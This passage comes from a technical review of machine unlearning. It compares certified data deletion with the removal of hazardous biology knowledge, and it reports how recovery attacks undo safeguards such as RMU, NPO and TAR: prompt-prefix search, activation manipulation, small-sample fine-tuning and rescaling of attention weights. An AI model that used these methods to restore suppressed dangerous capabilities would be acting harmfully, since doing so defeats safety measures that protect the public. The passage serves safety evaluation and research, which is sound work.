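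Developers often compress a model, fine-tune it for a particular use, or train a smaller model on its answers. A proof about the original model covers one of these derived models only if that model has its own link in the chain. The FTC's order against Everalbum covered anything developed even partly from the data, but such an order works only if the company's records show what it made. A developer also can't delete copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. Even for the original model, someone who sees only a website's answers needs further evidence that the website is running the model in the proof.

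Finally, deletion doesn't stop a model from guessing correctly about a patient whose record it never saw. The patient may have grounds to complain about such a guess, since the GDPR defines personal data to include any information relating to an identifiable person. But a proof that the hospital had deleted the record would still be correct.

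## How safety tests look for hazardous knowledge that remains

A developer who wants to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model usually has no deletion request to answer and no complete list of documents to delete. Testers therefore attack the model to find out whether a determined person can still get the knowledge out, and how much effort that takes.

The attacks differ most in the access they require. Someone using a model through a website can only send it questions. Someone who has the weights can also read the model's activations or train it further.

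| Access | What the tester measures | The adversary's budget | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | How much removed knowledge the right prompt can draw out | The number of prompts and their length | A score well above the one on plain questions |
| Reading activations | Whether a tool can find the answer inside the network when the model doesn't give it | A copy of the weights and a decoding tool, but no further training of the model | Answers turn up more often than in a model that never had the knowledge |
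| Changing the weights | How far and how fast the score climbs | Training examples, steps, computing time, and the number of settings the adversary can try | A score near the original model's after training that could not have taught the answers |

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider unlearning to have failed if even one attack recovers significant accuracy, provided that the attack leaves the weights unchanged or trains only on data with little or no bearing on the removed knowledge. A model trained on enough biology textbooks can learn biology again, so its correct answers are evidence of failed removal only if the knowledge was still in the model before the attack.

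### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Łucki and colleagues attacked three copies of Zephyr-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues had demonstrated RMU. One copy had been trained with RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, and another with NPO, which makes the model less likely to produce such text. For comparison, they gave the third copy ordinary safety training, which taught it to refuse hazardous questions. The original model answered 64.4 per cent of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

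| Attack | Access at the time of the test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| A prompt prefix found by automated search | Questions | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Decoding answers from activations | Reading activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Cancelling the patterns that the safeguard adds to activations | Altering activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
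| Removing a small share of the weights | Changing weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | Changing weights | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

Cancelling the patterns that RMU had added brought the score back to the original level without changing the weights, so the weights must still have contained the knowledge. Decoding RMU's activations had given a score barely above the one without any attack, so a tester who used only that method would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

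NPO resisted knowledge recovery better than RMU, but the model's score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, fell to 52.1 per cent, five points lower than after RMU.

The five examples came from the forget set, so they might have taught the model a little, though they can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions. Training on ten examples from the retain set gives stronger evidence, because that set by definition has no overlap with the forget set. Those ten raised RMU's score to 61.6 per cent, the refusal-trained model's to 57.0 and NPO's to 52.7. A thousand such examples fully restored all three. Łucki and colleagues concluded that both unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, mainly obscured the knowledge, as refusal training is known to do.

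### Searching for a prompt

Prompt attacks matter most for models that people can reach only through a website. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find their prefix, but anyone could have used it afterwards. *REBEL* (2026) describes an automated search that works by querying the model. On a subset of WMDP where unlearned models scored near 25 per cent with standard prompts, it reports success rates of up to 93 per cent.

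That figure needs a control, because nine random guesses at a question with four options will include the right answer about 92 per cent of the time. A search that keeps changing the prompt until the model picks the right letter could do very well even against a model that has none of the tested knowledge. Luck is a less likely explanation on TOFU, where the model has to write its answer. There the search recovered 60 per cent of the answers from a model treated with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but only 8.25 per cent (up from 1.75) from one treated with gradient difference.

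*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that prompting is a more convincing test than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning produces a new model and so doesn't test the one the developer unlearned. Its prompt-only attack recovered about twice as much knowledge as an approach that samples many answers. This argument for prompting makes sense for a model that users can reach only through a website. But once the weights are public, an adversary can fine-tune the model, so the developer has to consider what the fine-tuned version could do.

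A prompt search may fail because of a flaw in the search, even when the model still has the knowledge. Li and colleagues had reported that RMU resisted GCG, a standard automated prompt search. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU's noise can disrupt the standard version of GCG. Their adapted version produced the prefix that raised RMU's score to 53.9 per cent.

### Reading the activations

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 publicly released models that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors by one of eight methods. They asked each model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them. If the model didn't produce the name, they used a tool that translates activations from the middle and later layers into words, and checked whether part of the name was among the ten words it ranked highest. With A as the share of such questions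 where it was,

access score = (A of the unlearned model − A of the reference) / (A of the original − A of the reference)

The reference model, which never trained on the forgotten authors, can produce a few hits by chance, so the formula subtracts its hit rate from those of the other two models. If a name turns up on 10 per cent of questions in the reference, 60 per cent in the original and 45 per cent in the unlearned model, the score is (45 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.7.

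The median score was 0.69, and 85 per cent of the models had more hits than the reference. NPO did best, with a median of 0. The median for RMU was 0.88, whereas decoding on WMDP was near chance. The two tests used different data and different tools. Song and colleagues accounted for how later layers transform the activations, while Łucki and colleagues decoded them directly.

To find out whether the score predicts recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. The score correlated more weakly with the amount recovered, at 0.35. For individual facts, the score predicted recovery no better than chance. A tester could use such a tool to compare models but not to certify that a particular fact is gone.

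Developers might train against the tool, but this can make knowledge harder for the tool to detect without removing it. When Song and colleagues trained against it, the access score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of held-out answers that came back after fine-tuning rose from 28 to 39 per cent.

### Testing facts that the attacker never sees

The results of fine-tuning attacks are hard to interpret because fine-tuning adds information to the model. If a score recovers after a hundred steps, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and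 tested it on the remaining fifth.

For example, the forget set might include the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948, and the year Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole, 1911. Retraining the model on the first date gives it no information about the second. If the model then answers the Amundsen question with 1911 far more often than it would by guessing, it must have kept that date all along. Retraining can still affect this answer indirectly, because unlearning suppressed both dates together and reversing the suppression of one may reverse it for the other.

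By the demanding standard that underlies these tests, information about a date is gone only if the weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, even if the true date had been different.

Deeb and Roger used Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights, and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. They considered only settings that cost the model at most 5 per cent of its accuracy on retained material. The retraining set had 628 questions and the test set 157. They calculated

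recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method.

Guessing inflates the recovery rate somewhat. If the original model scores 60 per cent on questions with four options, a model that only guesses would score 25 per cent, which counts as a recovery rate of 42 per cent. At a recovery rate of 88 per cent, the unlearned model would score 53 per cent, so it would still have regained about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

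The design depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger included a control. They invented random birthdays for random names, then took a model that had never learned any of them and trained it on some. Its best score on the others was 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing.

Next, the researchers taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35 per cent. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. Since models also learn about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, tests on TOFU may overestimate how well a method would work on dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

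The same design is hard to apply to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which nobody could divide into independent facts. Even WMDP contained questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions, and Deeb and Roger had to filter these out before using it.

### When the test teaches the answers

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some recovery tests supply the knowledge they appear to find. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors that TOFU describes. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model had never read about those other authors, so the improvement must have come from patterns the questions share.

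If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester might have taken the improvement for hidden knowledge. Choosing facts about different people is therefore not enough to make them independent. Testers also need to run the attack on a model that never had the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. Song and colleagues likewise attacked their reference model and subtracted its gains:

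excess recovery = recovery of the unlearned model − recovery of the reference under the same attack

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) compares how well unlearned image classifiers and matching retrained models recover a forgotten category. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many unlearned models recovered the category well, and better than the retrained model did. On Tiny-ImageNet, more of them did no better than the retrained model. This comparison is harder to make for hazardous knowledge, because developers rarely have a reference model that never saw the subject.

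Prompts can also add information. The prefix used by Łucki and colleagues had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry roughly 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying the answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,430 bits, so the prefix had room for them. But the search for the prefix used only six questions, and it is hard to see where the answers to the rest would have come from if not the model.

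An experiment by Feng and colleagues further supports the objection. They trained a small model on WMDP's biosecurity answers until it overfitted, then used seven questions to search for a prefix on that model. When they gave the prefix to the original model, its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The prefix may have carried some answers, or it may have made the model better at multiple-choice tests. Either effect could also explain part of the rise in an unlearned model's score.

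Results also change with the task. With the prefix, RMU's model scored 53.9 per cent when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out. After fine-tuning, scores based on letters returned to the original level, but scores based on the probability of each option's text did not, especially for models unlearned with NPO. In one test of how easily a short prompt could elicit the written answer, NPO did worse than no unlearning.

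The form of the training data also matters. Feng and colleagues found that relearning generally took fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar sentence structure as the neglected cause of relearning from harmless text, and questions an earlier finding that such text restores forgotten knowledge mainly when it concerns the same topic. It describes a case where text about the same people in a different format restored nothing. A tester who selects training text only by topic could therefore miss an effective attack.

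Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearning. Minimal information injection means a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing. They want testers to state how much information an attack may add and to report results for several answer formats.

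These criticisms weaken many individual figures, but the evidence still indicates that the methods Łucki and Deeb tested leave knowledge in the models. RMU's model could hardly have learned the answers to several hundred questions from ten retain-set examples, and the birthday control makes re-teaching an unlikely explanation for the 88 per cent recovery rate.

### Relearning under a wider search

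By 2026 researchers were also testing methods built to resist fine-tuning. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared ten earlier defences on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Nine altered a trained model, and one relied on filtered pretraining data. For each, they counted the training steps needed to pass 60 per cent at up to five learning rates. Most of the methods looked resistant at the lowest rate, and none did at the highest:

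| Model | Score before the attack | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 steps (55.8%) | 23 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached in 510 steps (50.6%) | 46 steps |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | Not reached in 510 steps (44.4%) | 50 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 steps (30.7%) | 66 steps |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 steps | 10 steps |

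Tampering attack resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The model seemed almost immune at the lowest learning rate, but at five times that rate it passed 60 per cent in 126 steps.

The original model scored only 48.2 per cent, so any gain above that came from the training, whether it taught facts or test-taking. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge each method left behind, but a better one of tamper resistance, the effort needed to make the model useful for harm again. The nine methods that alter a trained model took 20 to 66 steps at the highest rate, compared with 10 for a model with no protection.

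The breadth of the search matters so much because an adversary needs only one attack that works. If testers try several,

measured resistance = the smallest effort, among the attacks tried, that reaches the threshold

Adding an attack to the list can lower this number but never raise it, so a developer who reports only one setting is reporting the highest value that a wider search could give. Many defences work by making training inefficient in some settings, and an adversary can choose others. In this experiment, running all five learning rates for the full 510 steps would take 2,550 steps, which is little computation for someone who wants the result.

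Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) reported partial resistance to relearning in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They added BECON to NPO, a hardening method that reshapes the model so that a training step on harmful data has less effect. They then fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on samples from the biosecurity forget set and measured unlearning effectiveness (1 minus accuracy on the exam). After 60 samples, effectiveness was 0.37 for NPO alone and 0.64 for NPO with BECON.

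An effectiveness of 0.37 means that the model with plain NPO answered 63 per cent correctly. Łucki and colleagues measured about the same score for the original Zephyr, so plain NPO had lost nearly all its effect. After the same attack, the hardened model answered 36 per cent correctly, about 10 points more than before it. The difference between the two models is real, but the published comparison varies the number of samples and training passes, not the learning rate.

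Nguyen and colleagues varied the learning rate in a separate test, where they fine-tuned a hardened model to follow harmful instructions. About 1 per cent of its answers were harmful at the two lowest rates and about 55 per cent at the two highest, where it did no better than TAR. They write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it". Rosati and colleagues had also tested a different hardened version of NPO, which didn't reach 60 per cent at the lowest rate but took only 63 steps to get there at the highest. A wider search might well reduce the 0.64 too.

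Comparisons between methods also need a common starting point, since a model that forgot less has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models whose accuracy after unlearning was nearly identical. It then retrains them on some facts and tests them on others, as Deeb and Roger did. On both datasets, models unlearned with its hardened method had lower accuracy after the attack than the baseline models, and their starting scores were too close to explain the improvement.

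Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, alters the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. At a strong enough setting, it withstood every learning rate they tried in the relearning test. They also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, along with a broad class of similar ones, by enlarging the model, and that the extra size grows only linearly.

A model can also seem to resist relearning because unlearning has ruined it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B a fixed amount of relearning. The RMU model's accuracy on hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points. The gradient ascent and gradient difference models regained about one point at most, but they were broken, with perplexity on ordinary text at least a hundred times its original value. Models from three other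 methods regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them. A small recovery indicates successful unlearning only if the model had lost the hazardous knowledge and still worked before relearning.

### How much resistance outside testers find

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in August 2026 in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, using mostly evidence from 2025 and earlier. They report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, even the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

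Even if an attacker needs thousands of training steps to recover the knowledge, that may be a weak barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much it would slow an attacker down.

Developers have no standard procedure for these tests. Some measure attacks in training steps, while others use tokens, computing time or human effort, so results are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. No one can test every attack, since each combination of data, learning rate, training method and number of steps requires a separate experiment. Most studies focus on fine-tuning, although merging models, removing weights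 or storing them at lower precision can also weaken safeguards.

### What exam scores and failed attacks leave open

Most of these results are scores on WMDP, and some of its questions have little to do with danger. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a human review of 128 of its cybersecurity questions, 20 of which tested harmless knowledge, such as which command compresses files. The model in that study scored 58 per cent before unlearning. If it lost all the dangerous knowledge and kept the rest, its expected score would be

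(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

A method that lowers the score to 25 per cent may therefore have removed something useful, even though it looks better on the benchmark.

A high score can also be misleading. With Łucki and colleagues' prefix, the model unlearned with RMU chose the right option much more often, but its conversational answers were often wrong and overconfident.

A model with a low score may still be able to use hazardous information from a document it is given. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats but could answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. If a model can search the web, a recovery test without such documents would miss this risk.

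The knowledge that an attack recovers is a lower bound on what an adversary could recover, so a failed attack doesn't rule out success with a different attack or a larger budget. Deeb and Roger note that their own test might miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on some facts might then not uncover the others, and the model would pass while still holding all of them. They tried to build a difficult case by teaching a model birthdays in the first half of its layers and then suppressing selected ones by changing only the second half. Retraining raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent, so the test detected that form of hiding, but they don't know how well the result applies to hiding that arises naturally.

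## What passing one test implies about the other

A recovery test covers only the attacks somebody has tried, while a deletion certificate covers every attack on the finished model, including those nobody has invented yet. But the certificate guarantees only that the model is close to the retrained reference, so if the reference is easy to attack, the certified model may be just as easy to attack.

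### How much protection a deletion certificate gives

Suppose a developer uses a certified method to delete a collection of virology papers, and an attacker then tries to get a dangerous laboratory protocol out of the new model. The attacker might search for a prompt, decode the activations or fine-tune the weights. In each case the attack starts from the model and ends in success or failure, so it divides all possible models into those it works on and those it doesn't. The (ε, δ) definition applies to every set of models, including the set this attack works on. If the attack succeeds on the reference with probability p, then

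probability of success on the certified model ≤ e^ε × p + δ

The limit also holds for an attack that makes random choices, because it holds for each possible outcome of those choices and therefore for the average over them.

Under the general rule of post-processing, no calculation that starts from two models can make them easier to tell apart than the models themselves. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves this for differential privacy, whose definition uses the same inequalities as certified unlearning. The rule's application to hazardous knowledge follows directly from the definition of certified unlearning.

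The definition also limits how often attacks fail. The attack fails on the reference with probability 1 − p, which can be at most e^ε times the probability that it fails on the certified model, plus δ. Rearranging gives a second limit:

probability of success on the certified model ≤ 1 − (1 − p − δ) / e^ε

Both limits hold, so the lower one applies. For example, if ε = 0.5 (so e^ε is about 1.65) and δ is negligible, an attack that works on 5 per cent of retrained models works on at most about 8 per cent of certified ones. If it works on 60 per cent of retrained models, the first limit is 99 per cent and the second is 76 per cent. A limit that high gives a developer little reassurance.

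The same inequalities also give lower limits. With δ = 0, the attack's success rate on the certified model has to fall within these ranges:

| Epsilon | 5% success on the reference | 60% success on the reference | 95% success on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5–5.5% | 56–64% | 94.5–95.5% |
| 0.5 | 3–8% | 36–76% | 92–97% |
| 1 | 2–14% | 22–85% | 86–98% |
| 3 | 0.2–95% | 3–98% | 5–99.8% |

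At ε = 3 the ranges are so wide that the certificate is almost useless for predicting an attack.

These limits assume that the attacker has only the new model. Someone who kept an earlier release can attack that instead. The limits also depend on which reference the certificate uses. For noisy fine-tuning, the reference goes through the same noisy procedure, so p is the attack's success rate on that noisier model.

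The certificate also has to cover the weights. Yoon and colleagues note that researchers can instead define approximate unlearning by a model's behaviour on some range of prompts. Closeness in behaviour limits attacks that use those prompts, but it doesn't limit fine-tuning attacks, because two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to further training.

To estimate p, a developer has to retrain several models and attack them, but unlearning was meant to avoid retraining. For large language models, the bound is therefore more useful for reasoning about what deletion can achieve than for calculating a particular risk.

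The bound applies to skills as well as facts. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on mathematical solutions that the developer had no right to use. The developer could pass a crude test by making the model fail on those problems, even though the model could still solve similar ones with the skill it had gained. Matching the retrained reference is a stricter test. The model may keep the skill only if the reference can solve such problems without having trained on the solutions. The model would also have to lose a hazardous skill that came only from the deleted data.

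### When the retain set still teaches the hazard

Suppose that the deleted papers were only a small part of the virology in the training data. The developer runs the same attack on each model, gives it an exam on hazardous biology, and considers it unsafe if it scores above a threshold. Of every hundred retrained models, 95 fail this safety test.

Here a strict certificate works against safety. Only 5 per cent of retrained models pass the knowledge-recovery test, so at ε = 0.5 at most 8 per cent of certified models can pass it. At least 92 per cent must therefore fail, a stronger bound than the 58 per cent minimum obtained by applying the definition only to failures. The developer can't raise the pass rate above 8 per cent without loosening the certificate.

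To get failures down to 5 per cent, the developer needs 95 per cent of certified models to pass, which is 19 times the share of retrained models that do. So e^ε has to be at least 19, and ε at least ln 19, or about 2.9. In general, lowering the failure rate from p to q requires

ε ≥ the larger of ln(p/q) and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

again leaving δ aside. Going from 60 per cent to 5 requires an ε of about 2.5, and going from 99 per cent to 1 requires about 4.6.

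This calculation also follows directly from the definition. Dolgova and Stich use the same kind of inequality to argue that noisy fine-tuning can't be much faster than retraining, but they apply it to a different event, a model's accuracy falling below a target.

The conflict arises because a successful safety intervention is easy to detect. Kairouz and colleagues restate the definition as a limit on anyone who tries to tell two distributions apart:

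e^ε × false alarm rate + missed detection rate ≥ 1 − δ

The same holds with the two rates exchanged. Suppose an observer guesses that a model is the unlearned one whenever it passes the safety test. The false alarms are the 5 per cent of retrained models that pass, and the missed detections are the 5 per cent of unlearned models that fail. Substituting 0.05 for both rates gives 19 again. The safety test therefore separates unlearned models from retrained ones more reliably when the developer is better at removing the hazard.

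For a large language model, the conflict is probably sharper than these figures suggest. Exam scores may vary so little between training runs that every retrained model fails. In that case, a certified model can pass with probability at most δ, however large ε is. For example, if δ = 0.00001 and no retrained model ever scores below 58 per cent, a certified model has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring near the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

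If a model retains nothing from the forget set but still knows the subject from other documents, the person who asked for the deletion would have no reason to complain, and a deletion audit would find nothing wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that membership inference may find no trace of the forget set in such a model. The same attack might even show that other documents on the subject were in the training data. They conclude that membership inference on the forget set is the wrong test when the goal is to remove dangerous behaviour.

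### Deleting first and suppressing afterwards

A developer can avoid this conflict by changing the reference. The definition that Koloskova and colleagues use requires only that some procedure without access to the forget set would produce nearly the same distribution of models. That procedure doesn't have to stop at retraining. The developer can delete the data with a certified method and then run a separate step that suppresses hazardous knowledge. As long as the second step never uses the deleted data, it is post-processing, and the certificate carries over with the same ε and δ:

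delete the record, then suppress the hazard ≈ retrain without the record, then suppress the hazard

Koloskova and colleagues rely on the same principle when they finish their procedure with ordinary training on the retain set. The definitions directly imply that the principle also applies to hazard suppression.

Suppose a hospital's model was trained on a patient's record and a large amount of virology. The developer deletes the record with a certificate of ε = 0.5, then applies RMU using virology papers unrelated to the patient. RMU does not make the record easier to detect from the model. If RMU lowers the safety-test failure rate of a model retrained without the record from 95 per cent to 5, the final model's failure rate is between 3 and 8 per cent. The final model no longer resembles one that was retrained without the record but not given RMU, but this difference reveals nothing about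 the patient.

The deleted record can influence the second step even if it is left out of that step's data. NPO and RMU both compare the model with an original version of it. If that version predates the deletion, the record can affect the result through the comparison, so the developer has to use the model that the deletion produced as the original. The record can also affect the result if the developer uses the old model to write the hazardous text for the second step, or chooses settings by testing them on the old model.

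The order of suppression and deletion also matters. A deletion certificate that holds for any training method also holds for a model that has already been suppressed, so the developer could suppress first and delete afterwards. But if deletion is done by noisy fine-tuning, it trains the model on the retain set. If that set still contains virology text, the deletion could restore what RMU had suppressed.

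The combination fails when the developer suppresses the hazard using the same hazardous documents it wants to delete. Suppose a publisher asks the developer to remove a virology paper, and the developer uses that paper as RMU's hazardous text. The final weights then depend on the paper. Comparing the model with a retrained model that also went through RMU on the paper wouldn't help, because the retrained model would depend on the paper too.

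Some certified methods, such as the Newton step, use the forget set. If a similar proof for a suppression method compared the model with the plain retrained reference at a small ε, the conflict calculation would apply again, and the model couldn't be much safer than the reference.

A developer can instead use other papers on the same subject that no deletion request covers. Those papers then influence the model, so if their publisher later asks for deletion, the developer has to remove that influence too, or return to the model from before the suppression step and repeat the step with different papers.

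### Why resistance to attack doesn't show deletion

Pushing a model's accuracy on deleted data below that of a retrained model can make the deleted data easier to detect. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then removed half the images in one category. A network retrained without those images misclassified 9.5 per cent of them. After gradient ascent, the original network misclassified 61.4 per cent. An auditor who knows roughly what error rate retraining produces could tell the two networks apart from that rate alone.

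In the same experiment, a membership attack classified every removed image as training data after gradient ascent, but missed 22.5 per cent of them on the retrained network. The gradient-ascent network's poor answers about the images were therefore no evidence that it had deleted them.

SCRUB, the teacher-student method, is a clearer case of resistance without deletion. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned each network on the forget set and counted the passes through the data until its loss on that set was within 5 per cent of the original network's. The retrained network took about 17 passes and SCRUB's had not reached that level after 30, so a developer using only this test would rank SCRUB above exact deletion. But the membership attack missed only 7.1 per cent of the removed images after SCRUB, compared with 22.5 per cent after retraining.

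Auditors don't always find such a mark. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* tested gradient ascent on Shakespeare's plays and found almost none, although the attack may have been too weak.

A mark left by unlearning counts against data deletion only if it depends on the deleted data. Suppressing virology with papers unrelated to a patient's record makes a model unusually bad at virology, whether or not that record was in the training data. Gradient ascent on the record itself leaves a mark that identifies the patient.

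### Slightly altered copies of the forgotten examples

An unlearned model can also match a retrained one on the forget set itself and differ from it on slightly altered copies. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. They add small random changes to a forgotten image, give many such copies to both models, and calculate

residual knowledge = share the unlearned model classifies correctly / share the retrained model classifies correctly

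If the unlearned model classifies 90 of 100 altered copies of a forgotten image correctly and the retrained model classifies 60 correctly, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still retains some information about the image. On CIFAR-10, more than 7 per cent of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge even when the alterations were small enough that people would hardly notice them. Fine-tuning on the retain set left the ratio about as high as in the original network. Gradient ascent gave a ratio below 1 even on unaltered images, another sign that it had lowered the network's accuracy on forgotten images below that of the retrained model.

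Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement between the models is inevitable when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. In such spaces, almost every point is close to any region that fills half the space. So if two models disagree on half of all possible inputs, a small change can turn most images on which they agree into ones on which they don't. The proof assumes at least this much disagreement, a condition they consider easy to meet when a model has more than two categories to choose from. This is less demanding than disagreement on half of all real photographs, because most possible inputs look like noise.

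The finding is consistent with the post-processing bound. A revealing alteration is computed from the model, so a certificate covers the search for one, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments compare one unlearned model with one retrained model, whereas a certificate compares the distributions of models that unlearning and retraining could produce. Two models retrained from different random starting weights would also disagree on some altered images. The ratio doesn't show how much disagreement to expect between them, because the retrained model is compared only with itself and so scores exactly 1.

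Chance differences should fall both above and below 1, so an average above 1 over the whole forget set is harder to attribute to chance. For methods without a certificate, such an average is evidence of failed deletion that a test on the original images would miss.

Hsu and colleagues' remedy, RURK, trains on the retain set while penalising correct answers on altered copies of the forgotten images. In the CIFAR-10 test it kept the ratio near 1 for small changes and pushed it lower for larger ones. But they say that protecting against larger changes makes the loss less smooth, which would give a certified version of the method a larger ε. They tested only image classifiers and leave text, where an altered copy might be a paraphrase, as an open problem.

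### When the two goals coincide

As Triantafillou and colleagues define them, the two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the hazard. A procedure that matches the retrained reference then achieves both.

The condition is hard to meet because the same facts recur across training data. If ten thousand documents contain a fact about influenza and the developer deletes 9,900 of them, the model may still learn it from the remaining hundred. Exact deletion would leave the influence of those hundred in place, while a hazard-removal method might generalise from the other 9,900 and remove that influence too. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how much of the subject the forget set must contain for that to work.

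A model may fail a recovery test even if the forget set was complete and the model is guaranteed to match the reference. It might work out the hazardous facts from harmless ones, as Barez and colleagues warned, or learn them quickly from a small amount of new data.

### Removed information and slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a hazard is not necessarily slow to learn it. Unlike the calculations above, this result does not follow directly from the definition of deletion.

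They measure information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. They examine two conditions:

- **Weights and data.** The weights have zero mutual information with a randomly drawn set of harmful documents. Training without the documents achieves this if they are independent of everything else that goes into training.
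- **Answers and internal representation.** What the model computes about a question has zero mutual information with the correct answer. No decoder, however good, can then do better than someone who ignores the question.

Neither condition guarantees that an attacker will need more than one training step. In the simplest example, the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer equals x, and the model's output is a × x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. This model meets both conditions, but one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then always right. A guarantee based on zero information alone therefore can't rule out recovery in a single step.

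Two models can also behave identically and relearn at different speeds. Suppose a model outputs a × b × x, where a and b are its weights. The output is always 0 whether a = 0 and b = 1 or both weights are 0, so querying the two models can't distinguish them. In the first case, one step of gradient descent again gives a perfect model. In the second, changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights.

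Transformers allow a similar change. A transformer decides which earlier words matter by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, every product stays the same, and so does every answer. But in terms of the original weights, each training step with plain gradient descent is now 64 times smaller for the queries and 64 times larger for the keys. An attacker who has the weights can make this change in one pass, without any data.

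Rosati and colleagues tried scaling on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after a procedure had scrambled what the model had learned about two categories of news. In a single run, scaling by a factor of 32 cut recovery from 280 training steps to 25, although the model's answers before the attack were the same.

Their training-order example is another way to separate the information a model contains from the time needed to recover it. The model is a single weight, which starts at 0 and is also its prediction. The training data contain one harmful example, labelled 1 or −1 at random, and several harmless ones labelled 0. Suppose there are ten examples, and each training step moves the weight halfway towards the label. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, nine harmless steps shrink the weight to about 0.001 or −0.001. In both cases the sign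 of the weight reveals the harmful label, so the weight contains the same one bit of information.

An attacker now fine-tunes on the harmful example, moving the weight a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, until the loss (half the squared error) is at most 0.01. By the paper's formula, this takes:

| Harmful example | Final weight | Information about its label | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
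| Last of ten | 0.5 or −0.5 | 1 bit | 12 |
| First of ten | About 0.001 or −0.001 | 1 bit | 19 |
| Left out | 0 | None | 19 |

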